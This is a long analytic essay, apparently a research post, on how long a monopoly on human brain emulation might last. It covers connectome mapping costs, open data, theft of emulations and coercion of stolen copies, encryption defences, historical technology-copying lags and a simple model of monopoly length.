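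Much of the missing know-how would be easy to pass on. Muñoz Arias lists the choices behind the simulated fly as about 150 numbered assumptions. Two of them change the network built from the published map. One switches a neuron from excitatory to inhibitory, correcting an error made by the model's general rule, and the other removes a set of connections. A rival could learn of both changes from a single email. Without them, a smell could leave about 7,900 neurons firing indefinitely.

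### Mouse and human brains

The largest public map of mouse brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, MICrONS, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded. The team recorded how more than 70,000 neurons in the tissue responded to videos before scanning it. The scan then gave the structure of about 60,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* used an AI model of the recordings to relate what neurons do to what they look like. An emulation project would have to do the same for human neurons, in far more detail and without recordings of most of the cells.

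In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a map of the whole mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Almost all the money would pay people to correct the tracing of neurons. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it could now take about five years and cost $100 million, though the essay also gives the cost as "low hundreds of millions". PATHFINDER, Google's automated proofreader, accounts for some of the difference. Researchers can also swell brain tissue with a polymer until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and the non-profit E11 Bio has found a way to make neurons easier to trace by giving them distinct colours.

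| Goal | Schons's estimate of cost | Schons's estimate of date |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of a fly or young zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years |
| First mouse wiring map | $100 million to a few hundred million | About five years' work |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human wiring map | About $100 billion at current equipment prices | None given |
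| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic and says that the emulations could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The new mapping estimate is at least 20 times lower than Wellcome's and depends on tools that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) plans to move more slowly, scanning a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and having the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, but its fly is weak evidence that it can.

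The cost estimates for humans are not quite consistent, because the map alone costs more than the finished emulation. Schons presumably expects equipment to get cheaper. Schons also predicts that the first human emulations will combine data from many people and won't have any one person's memories. Such an emulation might not be able to do a skilled job, so a commercially important monopoly could begin years after the first human emulation.

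The second human brain map would cost tens of billions of dollars rather than $100 billion, because the microscopes would already be built. The owner of the first scanning plant could therefore map new people much more cheaply than a rival that still had to build one.

### Who holds what

Most of the important datasets come from universities and non-profit institutes that let anyone download them. FlyWire's main teams are at Princeton and Cambridge. Researchers at Harvard and Princeton led the female brain-and-nerve-cord map that Minnick and colleagues used, and Harvard's public data archive hosts it. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map of a male fly that the Janelia research campus in Virginia made with Google. The map's files are also public, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers immediately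 had it playing the video game Doom. Outsiders evidently obtained and used the data very quickly, although this, like the worm in the fly's body, is no evidence that the model thinks like a fly.

Researchers don't always release everything at once. In March 2025, Harvard, Janelia and Google published a benchmark based on their recordings of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, while they were still correcting the wiring map. Companies share less. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* complained that Eon had announced its fly without a paper or any code.

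| Part of an emulation project | What anyone can get today | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring maps | Three adult flies, a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex | A scan of a whole human brain, which nobody has |
| Tracing tools | FlyWire's correction software, published methods for automatic tracing | Computers and trained staff to run them on a far larger brain |
| Simulators | Neuron simulators, physics engines, simulated fly bodies | Accurate rules for human neurons, which nobody has |
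| Scanning hardware | Microscopes on the open market, published recipes for preparing tissue | Thousands of machines and the skill to run them |
| Company data | Demonstrations and blog posts | The code and any unpublished recordings |

Scanning skill may spread too. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly map, wants to make the technology available across biology. But $19 million is far less than a human scanning plant would cost, and a company that had spent billions on one would have little reason to give its scans away. People might also refuse to let anyone publish scans of their brains.

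### Scans and rules

An emulation needs a scan of a brain and a set of rules for how neurons behave. The scan records what one particular brain is like, including which neurons connect and how strongly. The rules describe how any neuron of a given type responds to its inputs, and how its connections change as the brain learns. In an AI model, the weights correspond to the scan and the program that runs them corresponds to the rules. Unlike AI developers, who already know their program, brain researchers have to discover the rules.

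The rules for learning are probably the harder part. A neuron responds to a signal in milliseconds, and researchers have measured such responses for decades. Learning changes synapses over hours and days, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue. Without learning rules, an emulation might hold a short conversation but couldn't remember it the next day, which would make it useless for most jobs.

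If universities publish all the rules before anyone scans a human brain, the monopoly would depend on scanners and scans. A rival doing its own research would know what to build but would need years and tens of billions of dollars to build it. A thief would need only the runnable emulation, so the monopoly would be much more vulnerable to theft than to independent invention.

If several groups have scanned brains and only the rules for turning a scan into a working emulation are still secret, the monopoly depends on that knowledge. One leak would help every group that had a scan, because the rules would work for anyone's mind, while a stolen scan gives a rival only one person's.

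However, the rivals' scans might not contain what the rules require. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most current maps lack the molecular labels needed to predict what neurons do. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of such labels. If the leaked rules depended on a protein that a rival hadn't stained for, the rival would have to scan another brain. The leak would still save the rival years of research, but the owner might keep its monopoly until the new scan was finished.

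The basic rules for how neurons fire will probably be public by the time anyone can scan a human brain, since academics are working them out in flies, fish and mice. The learning rules are the most likely to stay secret, because nobody knows them yet and a well-funded company could find them first.

### Whether the field should stay open

The fly projects are a good argument for openness. Dorkenwald and colleagues compare their policy with the Bermuda Principles of 1996, under which the Human Genome Project released its DNA sequences daily. Several groups published discoveries from FlyWire while it was still unfinished, and members of the project noticed that the original images were mirror-reversed. Muñoz Arias could check Minnick and colleagues' result because the map, the neuron model and the simulated body were all public. Eon's critics could not run a similar check because they had nothing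 to rebuild. Open research would also let more rivals start at about the same time, which Eckersley and Sandberg thought safer if computers can be secured.

The main argument against openness is that partial results could speed up AI. A project has to understand many parts of the brain before it can emulate a whole one, and AI developers could use that knowledge much sooner, especially knowledge of the rules by which brains learn. People who already consider AI dangerous therefore worry that emulation research would increase the danger for decades before it produced an emulation.

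There is little evidence of this so far. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used FlyWire's wiring as the design of a neural network that learned to move a simulated fly. That is a much narrower result than a better general-purpose AI. AI has also advanced very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience. Secrecy might not prevent the harm, since a closed emulation project would produce the same partial results and AI companies could hire its staff. The worry would be much more serious if someone discovered how people learn so much from so few examples.

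Researchers could compromise by publishing maps and withholding learning rules, because a map alone is of little use to an AI developer. But if those rules were the last thing rivals lacked, the first emulation project's monopoly would depend on a secret that one departing employee could give away.

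## What a thief could do with a stolen emulation

A stolen emulation is software, but anyone who runs it has to deal with a person who has memories and loyalties and may not want to work for a thief. The file's value therefore depends partly on how that person behaves.

### What the thief would gain

The most obvious gain is labour for the cost of the computing. Suppose again that an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and rents for $200,000. A thief could run a stolen copy for $20,000 instead of paying the rent. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected stronger incentives to pirate emulations than any existing software, because emulated labour would be a much larger share of a business's costs.

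Theft would be most profitable while emulated workers were scarce. Hanson told Gizmodo that slavery is barely profitable when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages attracted slavers. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an emulation once copies of 1,000 different people compete for jobs. The engineer would then rent for $80,000 at most, and the thief would save no more than $60,000 a year on each copy instead of $180,000. A monopolist that keeps its prices high therefore gives thieves more reason to steal from it.

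The first emulation might be too expensive to run to be worth stealing as a worker. If it needed a cluster that cost $1.75 billion a year to rent, a thief would want it mainly for what the scanned person knew, such as which scanning method had worked or how the owner guarded its building. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations fear the theft of their minds because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. But if Schons is right that the first human emulations will combine data from many people and lack any one person's memories, they would hold few secrets.

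### Emulated engineers and their know-how

If the project had emulated one of its own scanning engineers to speed up its research, a thief who stole that emulation would also get some tacit knowledge of the kind that those who copied the American bomb lacked. This is an inference from what an emulation is, and nobody can test it yet.

Scanning needs a dead brain, so the first person emulated would have died before the project got a human emulation to work, and couldn't remember how it was done. Only an emulation that had then worked for the project would know. A thief would want the latest saved state of that emulation, which the owner could keep on separate machines from the copies that served customers.

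One engineer would also know only part of the process, like the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos. Running more copies wouldn't solve this, because a hundred copies of a staining specialist know no more about microscopes than one does. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and a thief might have to do the same. Sending a team of ten, at 100 terabytes each, would take nine days over a 10-gigabit connection.

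A stolen emulation of an engineer from the project could look at pictures of stained tissue and explain what had gone wrong. This would probably save the thief some ruined brains and failed experiments, but the thief's technicians would still need practice, and building a scanning plant would still take years. An owner worried about this kind of theft could scan someone who had never worked on the project, but would then have to train the emulation before it could help with research.

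### Whether the copy would cooperate

A stolen copy might refuse to work, or deliberately do the work badly. Threatening to delete it might achieve nothing. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could carry on with her life. A stolen copy might be similarly willing to be deleted if it knew that the owner still had the original. The threat would be much more frightening to a copy that didn't regard other copies as a continuation of its own life.

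The thief's main advantage is being able to restore the emulation from a saved state. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg discusses how people could stop an emulation, delete it and restore it from a backup without its later memories. A thief whose first approach failed could restore the same backup and try a different argument, promise or lie, using what they had learned from attempts the copy no longer remembered. Shulman describes how an owner could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and keep whichever did best. A thief could search for a cooperative copy in the same way.

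Suppose each new approach has a 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If each attempt takes an hour on a cluster that costs $200,000 an hour, all 300 would take less than two weeks and cost $60 million, which a leading state could easily afford. The copy's refusal would then have extended the owner's monopoly on useful emulated workers by only about two weeks.

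This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they all involve the same person in the same state of mind. Someone whom no argument or threat would move will still refuse on the 300th attempt. Restarting is therefore powerful against a reluctant person but perhaps useless against a determined one. Nobody knows how many people are that determined, because no interrogator has ever been able to start again with a prisoner who has forgotten the earlier attempts.

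The thief needs to get an emulation to cooperate only once, because the thief can save the copy that agreed to help. That copy might later change its mind. Shulman thought members of a loyal group might consent to deletion after a short time, before their values drifted. A thief could impose the same routine by running the cooperative copy for a day, deleting it and restarting from the saved version. This would work for tasks that take a few hours, but a copy working on a long research project must keep running to remember what it has learned, and that gives it time to reconsider.

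Deception would be harder to deal with. The thief could question several copies separately, but copies of one person might well invent the same lie. Computer code is easy to test, but advice about preparing a brain for scanning might take months to test, and if it failed, the thief couldn't easily tell sabotage from a technician's mistake. Khariton's team had to repeat the American calculations, and a rival would have to check a stolen expert's advice just as carefully.

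A thief could also try to alter the copy's mind directly. Shulman notes that the software could imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, but expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. If so, a copy that had already given in might be able to tell whether another copy was lying. Both ideas are much more speculative than restarting a saved file.

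### "Lena", a fictional leak

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working image of a human brain, that of a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo. Other people share the image without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to stop them. It becomes the most widely copied brain image in the world. The title refers to a photograph of a woman that engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

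The users in the story want a worker who is easy to manage. Most people's images panic soon after waking, but Acevedo's is cheerful and willing, so users give it tasks such as driving and warehouse work. The image also becomes easier to pass on as better compression reduces the file from about 1.1 exabytes to about 7 terabytes, which would cut the transfer time over a 10-gigabit connection from 28 years to under two hours.

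A reader in the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)* points out that users in the story apparently put a brain image through a "cooperation protocol" every time they start it, when they could do so once and save the result. The reader is right, and this makes a real leak look worse. After a public leak, one user who had obtained the emulated person's cooperation could publish the saved version, and nobody else would have to persuade the copy again.

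The same reader calls the story a parable about slavery and labour rights, and notes that qntm later wrote a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". The story therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. But users could plausibly settle on one familiar mind, because each new user could rely on what earlier ones had learned about managing it.

### Loyalty and contracts as defences

Shulman thought that emulations could themselves help prevent unlicensed copying. An owner could test copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly until it was sure of their loyalties. It could then make any number of copies from that trusted saved state. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its members could agree to limit their copying so that it didn't drive down their wages, and they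 wouldn't need courts to enforce the agreement.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of this more cheaply. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that the life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computing. Strong loyalty also has drawbacks. A group that keeps returning to one trusted version loses what individual copies have learned, and making people more loyal might make them less mentally agile. Hanson added that even a perfectly loyal group would need legal protection from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Once that law existed, applying it within the group would cost little more.

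Hanson has the better argument about ordinary business, but a hostile state could ignore both systems. The state would decide how many copies to run, even if loyal copies would choose to make fewer. No contract would bind a government that denied having the file. Sandberg has asked whether a contract still covers both copies when one party is copied. Even if a court decided that the stolen copy had to keep the owner's secrets, the court couldn't protect the copy from its captors.

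The law might still make it harder to sell stolen labour abroad. Hanson expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage, which could make governments more willing to impose sanctions. But a computer program or an engineering report needn't show who wrote it, and a state could use the copy only for its own research, without selling anything.

Shulman also proposed that states that distrust each other could enforce treaties with joint teams of emulated inspectors. Each state would contribute copies, the teams' messages would be short and public so that they couldn't contain codes, and the inspectors would regularly revert to earlier saved versions of themselves so that they couldn't carry secrets home. This might help control emulations once several states had them, but it would do little about the first theft, because a state hiding a stolen emulation would have strong reason to keep the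 inspectors out.

Loyalty would be more useful as a reason for a stolen copy to refuse to cooperate. An owner could stage a thousand captures and choose a volunteer whose copies never gave in. But even after a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a thief who made a thousand attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one copy to give in. The tests would also be cruel, because each copy would have to believe that someone had really captured it.

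Occasional loyalty tests might also make a stolen emulation harder to exploit. In Hanson's scenario, emulations agree to enter simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. When something unusual happens, they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. A stolen copy that woke up in an unfamiliar room might therefore assume that its owner was watching. The thief's best response would be to steal the simulated office too and give the copy its normal work. The copy might then do plenty of routine engineering, but it could become suspicious if someone posing as a colleague asked how to get into the building.

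The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) points out that the people who make emulations will initially choose which brains to copy and in what circumstances the copies wake. He thinks slavery will be one of their options if there are no moral or legal barriers. A thief would control the circumstances but would have to take whichever brain the owner had chosen. That gives the owner a reason to choose someone stubborn, but the owner also has a commercial reason to choose someone obedient, who might obey a thief too.

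The owner also needs its emulations to stay loyal, because one that was unhappy with its treatment could help an intruder or leak its own file. Hanson imagines some emulations that let anyone copy and run them. People may also refuse to be scanned if they don't trust the owner's security. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions the concern that a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone with different interests. It adds that this may worry people more if they think the emulation would really be them.

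### Encryption and locked hardware

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, warned that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could change or erase it, or copy it without the emulation ever finding out. He suggested that emulations should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. He also mentioned encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware as possible technical protections.

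Encryption protects a stored emulation better than a running one. An insider who stole encrypted drives could not run the emulation without the key, which the owner could keep in a separate device that takes several people to unlock. But a processor normally needs the unencrypted values for every neuron and synapse to compute what the emulation does next, so someone has to supply the key whenever the emulation starts.

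Locked hardware exposes less of the emulation while it runs. Some processors keep their memory encrypted, decrypt the data only inside the chip, and accept the key only if they are running approved software. A thief who copied the memory or tapped the cables would get encrypted data. To read it, the thief would have to break into the chips or find a flaw in the approved software. The owner would also need a way to save the emulation and move it when chips failed, and a thief could attack that system instead.

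The protection would probably be weakest at the beginning, when the project would have a monopoly to protect. To work out why an early emulation had become confused, engineers would need to examine its internal state, so the project might leave the protection off until the emulation worked reliably.

Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, which may be what Sandberg meant by encrypted simulation. Current methods typically make a computation thousands of times slower, or more. If a cluster like Colossus could barely run an emulation in real time, a thousandfold slowdown would make one day of thought take almost three years.

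*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) objects that the people who enforce such protections could abuse their power too. Whoever holds the keys can copy the emulation, and a government can order a company on its territory to hand over the keys. Chomanski would prefer emulations to pay competing security companies out of their earnings, and to be free to change companies or countries if one treated them badly. A stolen copy in a hostile state could not hire a security company or move to another country.

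But the copies still with the owner could pay someone to look for the stolen one. Chomanski suggests that security companies might find secret emulation laboratories by monitoring energy use. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips can draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A stolen emulation that needed that many would be hard to hide in an ordinary office building, but much easier to hide in a country that already ran large data centres for AI.

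## Estimating how long an emulation monopoly would last

Rivals have taken from days to years to copy a technology, depending largely on how much they still had to build. Each lag in the table is measured from the owner's first use of the technology, unless another starting point is given.

| Technology and rival | What the rival got | Time to get it | From then to a working copy | What the rival still had to build | Total lag |
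|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | Documents | 3 months | 46 months | Mines, reactors, a plutonium plant | 49 months |
| B-29 bomber, Soviet Union | Three aircraft | 2 months | 34 months | Engines and most of 105,000 parts | 36 months |
| V-2 rocket, Soviet Union | Factories, parts, German engineers | 10 months | 39 months | Alloys and instruments | 49 months |
| Nene jet engine, Soviet Union | Purchased engines | Britain sold them | 18–34 months | Alloys and a production line | 18–34 months from delivery |
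| Cavity magnetron, Germany | A captured valve | Days after its first use over Germany | 6–15 weeks | A copy of the valve, then a whole radar | 2–4 months for the valve |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, Germany | Nothing | Never | None | Everything | Over 5 years, until the war ended |
| F-22 stealth fighter, China | Probably some design data | 2 years or more | Up to 10 years | Engines, factories, test aircraft | 12 years |
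| EUV chip-printing machine, China | Former ASML engineers, used parts | Unclear | No working chip as of December 2025 | Mirrors and most other parts | About 7 years so far |
| LLaMA language model, the public | The weights | About a week | Days | Nothing | Under a month |

For the bomb and the B-29, getting the material took only about 6 per cent of the total lag, and manufacturing took nearly all the rest. An emulation thief with a large cluster would most resemble the people who downloaded LLaMA, though they needed only a laptop.

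### Bostrom's list of strategic technologies

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed when different countries acquired six technologies that mattered to the Cold War superpowers. Ord reproduces part of the list. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014) summarises Bostrom as concluding that the leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third country, and years after the first |
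|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 7 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 42 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 9, with missiles bought from the United States |
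| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 9 |

The six gaps average 26 months, but three were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. In the short cases, both superpowers already had large programmes when the leader succeeded, so those gaps show how close the race was rather than how long copying takes.

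The last column shows how much the result depends on having a determined rival. Without the other superpower, the gaps would have been 5 to 42 years. China could not have put a person into space in 1961 and for decades afterwards had more urgent uses for the money. An emulation project might therefore lead by months if it has one serious competitor, or by decades if it has none.

The length of a gap also depends on what counts as matching the first achievement. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its energy from fission, and counting it would cut the gap for fusion bombs from 36 months to 9. The American flight of May 1961 lasted 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit, so counting only orbital flights would lengthen the gap in human spaceflight from one month to ten. People would have similar arguments about when a rival's confused, slow emulation counted as a second one.

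A list of races also leaves out technologies that nobody else was racing to develop. Bostrom mentions, for example, that China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years. Adding stealth aircraft and EUV machines would lengthen the average monopoly considerably, while using a list of leaked software would shorten it to almost nothing.

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) used a wider sample of 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time from a product's commercial introduction until competitors entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. These products were important enough to attract competitors, so the average for all new products might well be longer. But the first human emulation would certainly attract competitors,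 and 3.4 years is a more useful starting point for a commercial project than anything in the history of nuclear weapons.

### The model

The monopoly lasts until a rival runs a stolen or leaked copy or makes an emulation through its own research, whichever comes first:

*M* = min(*s* + *a*, *r*).

All four quantities are in months, and the count starts on the day the owner first runs a working human emulation.

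- ***M*** is the length of the monopoly.
- ***s*** is the time until a rival has the files it needs, normally the runnable emulation and the emulation software.
- ***a*** is the further time until the rival has that copy running.
- ***r*** is the time until a rival succeeds independently.

For the atomic bomb, *s* was 3 months and *a* was 46 months. Based on historians' usual estimate of the time spying saved, *r* was 61 to 73 months, so *M* was 49 months.

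Stealing only part of what is needed, such as the neuron models, reduces *r* instead. A theft during development can make *s* zero or negative.

If several rivals are trying to steal the files, the monopoly lasts only until the first one succeeds. Suppose three governments are trying, each has a chance of success that stays the same from month to month, and each would need three years on average. The first theft would then come after one year on average. A project that looks safe from each rival may therefore be much less safe from all of them together.

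### Evidence for the three times

The time to theft, *s*, is the hardest to estimate because some thefts are never discovered. Files that outsiders already hold can leak within a week, as LLaMA's did. Files kept in one building should take longer to leak, but leading AI companies' security is probably still weak enough that a major government could steal their weights within a year or two if it made that a priority. For a site designed for security from the start, *s* might be much longer.

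The economist Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned about their work. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. This suggests that the owner's know-how would leak in a similar time, which is within Ord's range of two months to two years for atomic secrets. The data are weaker evidence about the emulation itself, because an employee can take know-how to a new job without stealing anything, but to take the emulation would have to smuggle out a file of hundreds of terabytes.

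Whether the thief already has enough computers largely determines *a*. In the online discussion of KatjaGrace's summary, the commenter Larks asked why someone with access to the leader's code couldn't run it as soon as the leader did. Daniel Filan suggested that the rival might take time to accept that its own technology wouldn't overtake the leader's, and that the code might be written for different computers.

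A competing project or incompatible chips could delay an emulation thief. A government that had spent ten years on its own scanning method might be reluctant to take the machines away from that project. Rewriting software for different chips could take months. A thief without the emulation software would have to reconstruct it, which could make *a* longer than *r*. The two to four years that Soviet engineers needed for bombers and rockets are relevant to *a* only if the thief has to manufacture chips.

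*r* depends mostly on how far the rival has got when the owner succeeds. If the rival's scanning plant is already running, *r* might be a few months, and if it hasn't started building one, ten years would not be surprising. DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first, and American engineers had a large electronic computer running about two years after Britain secretly did. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, needed no factory. British government cryptographers knew its two main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

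*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how quickly companies take up each other's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time needed to do and publish new research, so a rival in a hurry could probably use a published neuron model much sooner.

The historical trend in *r* differs between technologies. Competitors entered markets much faster in the 1970s than in 1900, but *Why China has not Caught up yet* argues that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate as they have become more complex. Both can be true because a typical consumer product is much simpler than a stealth fighter. A scanning plant with tens of thousands of electron microscopes is more like the fighter, so *r* is likely to be long if scanning is the last part to be developed and short if the last part is a set of rules for neurons.

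### Three worked examples

The inputs below are assumptions chosen to represent three situations. The last three columns show what happens to the monopoly when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Example, in months | *s* | *a* | *r* | *M* | *M* if *s* halves or doubles | *M* if *a* halves or doubles | *M* if *r* halves or doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast leak | 1 | 2 | 36 | 3 | 2.5 or 4 | 2 or 5 | 3 or 3 |
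| Guarded project | 12 | 6 | 48 | 18 | 12 or 30 | 15 or 24 | 18 or 18 |
| Rival short of computers | 12 | 36 | 60 | 48 | 42 or 60 | 30 or 60 | 30 or 48 |

In the fast leak, an employee posts the emulation and its software online a month after the first success. An AI company with a suitable cluster moves its other work elsewhere and has the emulation running two months later. Within the table's range, the time needed to start the copy matters more than the delay before the leak. Whether anyone leaks the files matters far more than either, since without the leak the monopoly would last 36 months instead of 3.

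In the guarded project, a foreign government steals the files after a year and spends six months adapting the software, so the monopoly lasts 18 months. Security matters most, because doubling the time to theft adds a year to the monopoly, while doubling the time to adapt the software adds six months. Independent research shortens the monopoly only if a rival is less than 18 months behind.

A theft after exactly 12 months is artificial. If the chance of theft is the same every month and the average wait is a year, the chance is about 8 per cent a month. Half of such projects would lose their files within about eight months and their monopoly within about 14. One in twenty would keep the monopoly for more than 42 months. An owner with good security could therefore lose its monopoly within a year through bad luck, and a careless owner could keep one for several years.

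The rival short of computers also steals the files after a year, but then needs three years to get enough machines. A rival would wait that long if computing prices halved every two years and its budget could buy only 35 per cent of the necessary cluster today. More computers would shorten the monopoly most directly, but halving *r* would shorten it just as much as halving *a*, because the rival would then finish its own emulation after 30 months.

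The rival could instead start immediately and run the emulation at about a third of human speed, as long as the file fits in memory. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 8 petabytes of fast memory, so 35 per cent of the cluster has 2.8 petabytes. That is enough for the smaller version of a level 4 emulation, which takes up 800 terabytes, and the monopoly would then end much sooner than in the example. The full version, at 8 petabytes, is too large, so the rival would have to keep fetching parts of it from slower storage and might wait for more chips instead.

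Which example is most realistic depends on the order in which the technologies arrive, which Sandberg modelled. If computing power comes last, most rivals would be short of computers, as in the third example. If scanning or neuron models come last, the fast leak and the guarded project are more realistic.

### How long the monopoly would seem to an emulation

A monopoly's length in subjective time, the time that an emulation experiences, is its calendar length multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a brain. At 100 times brain speed, the guarded project's 18 months would be 150 years of subjective time. The fast leak's 3 months would be 25 years, and the 48 months in the case where the rival is short of computers would be 400 years.

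But 150 years of thinking would produce less than 150 years of progress, because chemicals would still take as long to soak into a block of brain tissue and a factory would still need months to install new equipment. A fast emulation would think of an experiment in seconds and then wait what felt like a very long time for the result.

Suppose a share *w* of a research programme's time is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, and the rest is thinking that gets sped up 100 times. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / 100), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

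| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up | Progress in 18 months, in years at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 |
| 1 per cent | 50 | 75 |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 14 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 3 |

Mathematics and some kinds of programming might be near the top of the table, while research on preparing brains for scanning would be near the bottom. An owner that wanted rapid progress would probably use its emulations to improve their own software first, because the emulations could test many changes without waiting for anything from outside.

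The supply of computers is another limit. If running an emulation 100 times faster takes about 100 times the computing power, the owner could use the same machines to run 100 emulations at normal speed. Either way, the owner gets 150 researcher-years of work in 18 months, as much as a laboratory of 100 people would produce. A single fast emulation would be better at a long proof, where each step depends on the last, but otherwise the extra speed adds little to the total work done.

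In his exchange with Hanson, Shulman imagined someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies. Studying that fast means running at about 110,000 times brain speed. If one emulation at normal speed filled a cluster like Colossus, the owner would need about 110,000 such clusters to run it that fast.

### When the monopoly ends but the lead remains

After a theft, the stolen emulation changes only through what the thief does with it. Meanwhile, the owner's engineers keep correcting faults and reducing costs, and the owner's emulations keep learning.

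Suppose that every 12 months, the owner's improvements double the number of emulations a given cluster can run. In the guarded project, the thief first runs the stolen version at month 18, which ends the monopoly. That version is six months old by then, and the owner can already run about 1.4 times as many emulations on the same machines. If the thief makes no improvements of its own, the owner can run 8 times as many by month 48, three years after the theft.

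If a spy instead had continuing access and sent out each improvement, with a six-month delay before the thief could use it, the owner's advantage would stay at 1.4 times indefinitely. Sending out improvements would also be easier than the original theft, because the runnable emulation is huge, while most improvements would be software changes that might fit on a memory stick. A limit on outgoing data that delayed the theft of the emulation for years would do little to stop these updates.

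However, the spy would have to avoid discovery for years, while someone who stole the emulation once could then leave the country. The owner might also redesign its software so thoroughly that later improvements no longer worked with the stolen version. Bostrom compares a follower in a technology race to a cyclist who is sheltered by the riders in front until he falls too far behind. Similarly, a thief several versions behind might be unable to use the latest update without another copy of the whole emulation.

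The thief could also do its own research, with help from emulated researchers, and it might have more hardware than the owner. A government with ten times the owner's computers would still be running more emulations and producing more output after three years, even if it had found none of the improvements that made the owner's version 8 times more efficient.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), examines when a lead like this grows and when it fades. It models two competing economies with advanced AI and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In some simulations, imitation and slow investment let the follower catch up. In others, the leader learns from using its systems or reinvests the profits fast enough for the gap to keep growing. The gap can grow even if the AI doesn't speed up AI research.

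Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small. If emulations work the same way, a theft in the first year could prevent the owner's lead from becoming permanent, while the same theft three years later might only make the rival a stronger second. The simulations assume that AI can replace human labour completely and reliably. The first emulations may be too expensive to do this, so the simulations are more relevant to the years after emulations become cheap.

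### Whether a short monopoly would matter

If leaks are fast, a monopoly might last only a few months or years, which could be too brief to matter. That depends on how long the owner needs to turn its emulations' work into money, factories or weapons. If that takes longer than the monopoly lasts, perhaps because customers are slow to accept emulated workers, the owner will have competitors before it can do much. Hanson allowed that a leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but didn't expect it to take over.

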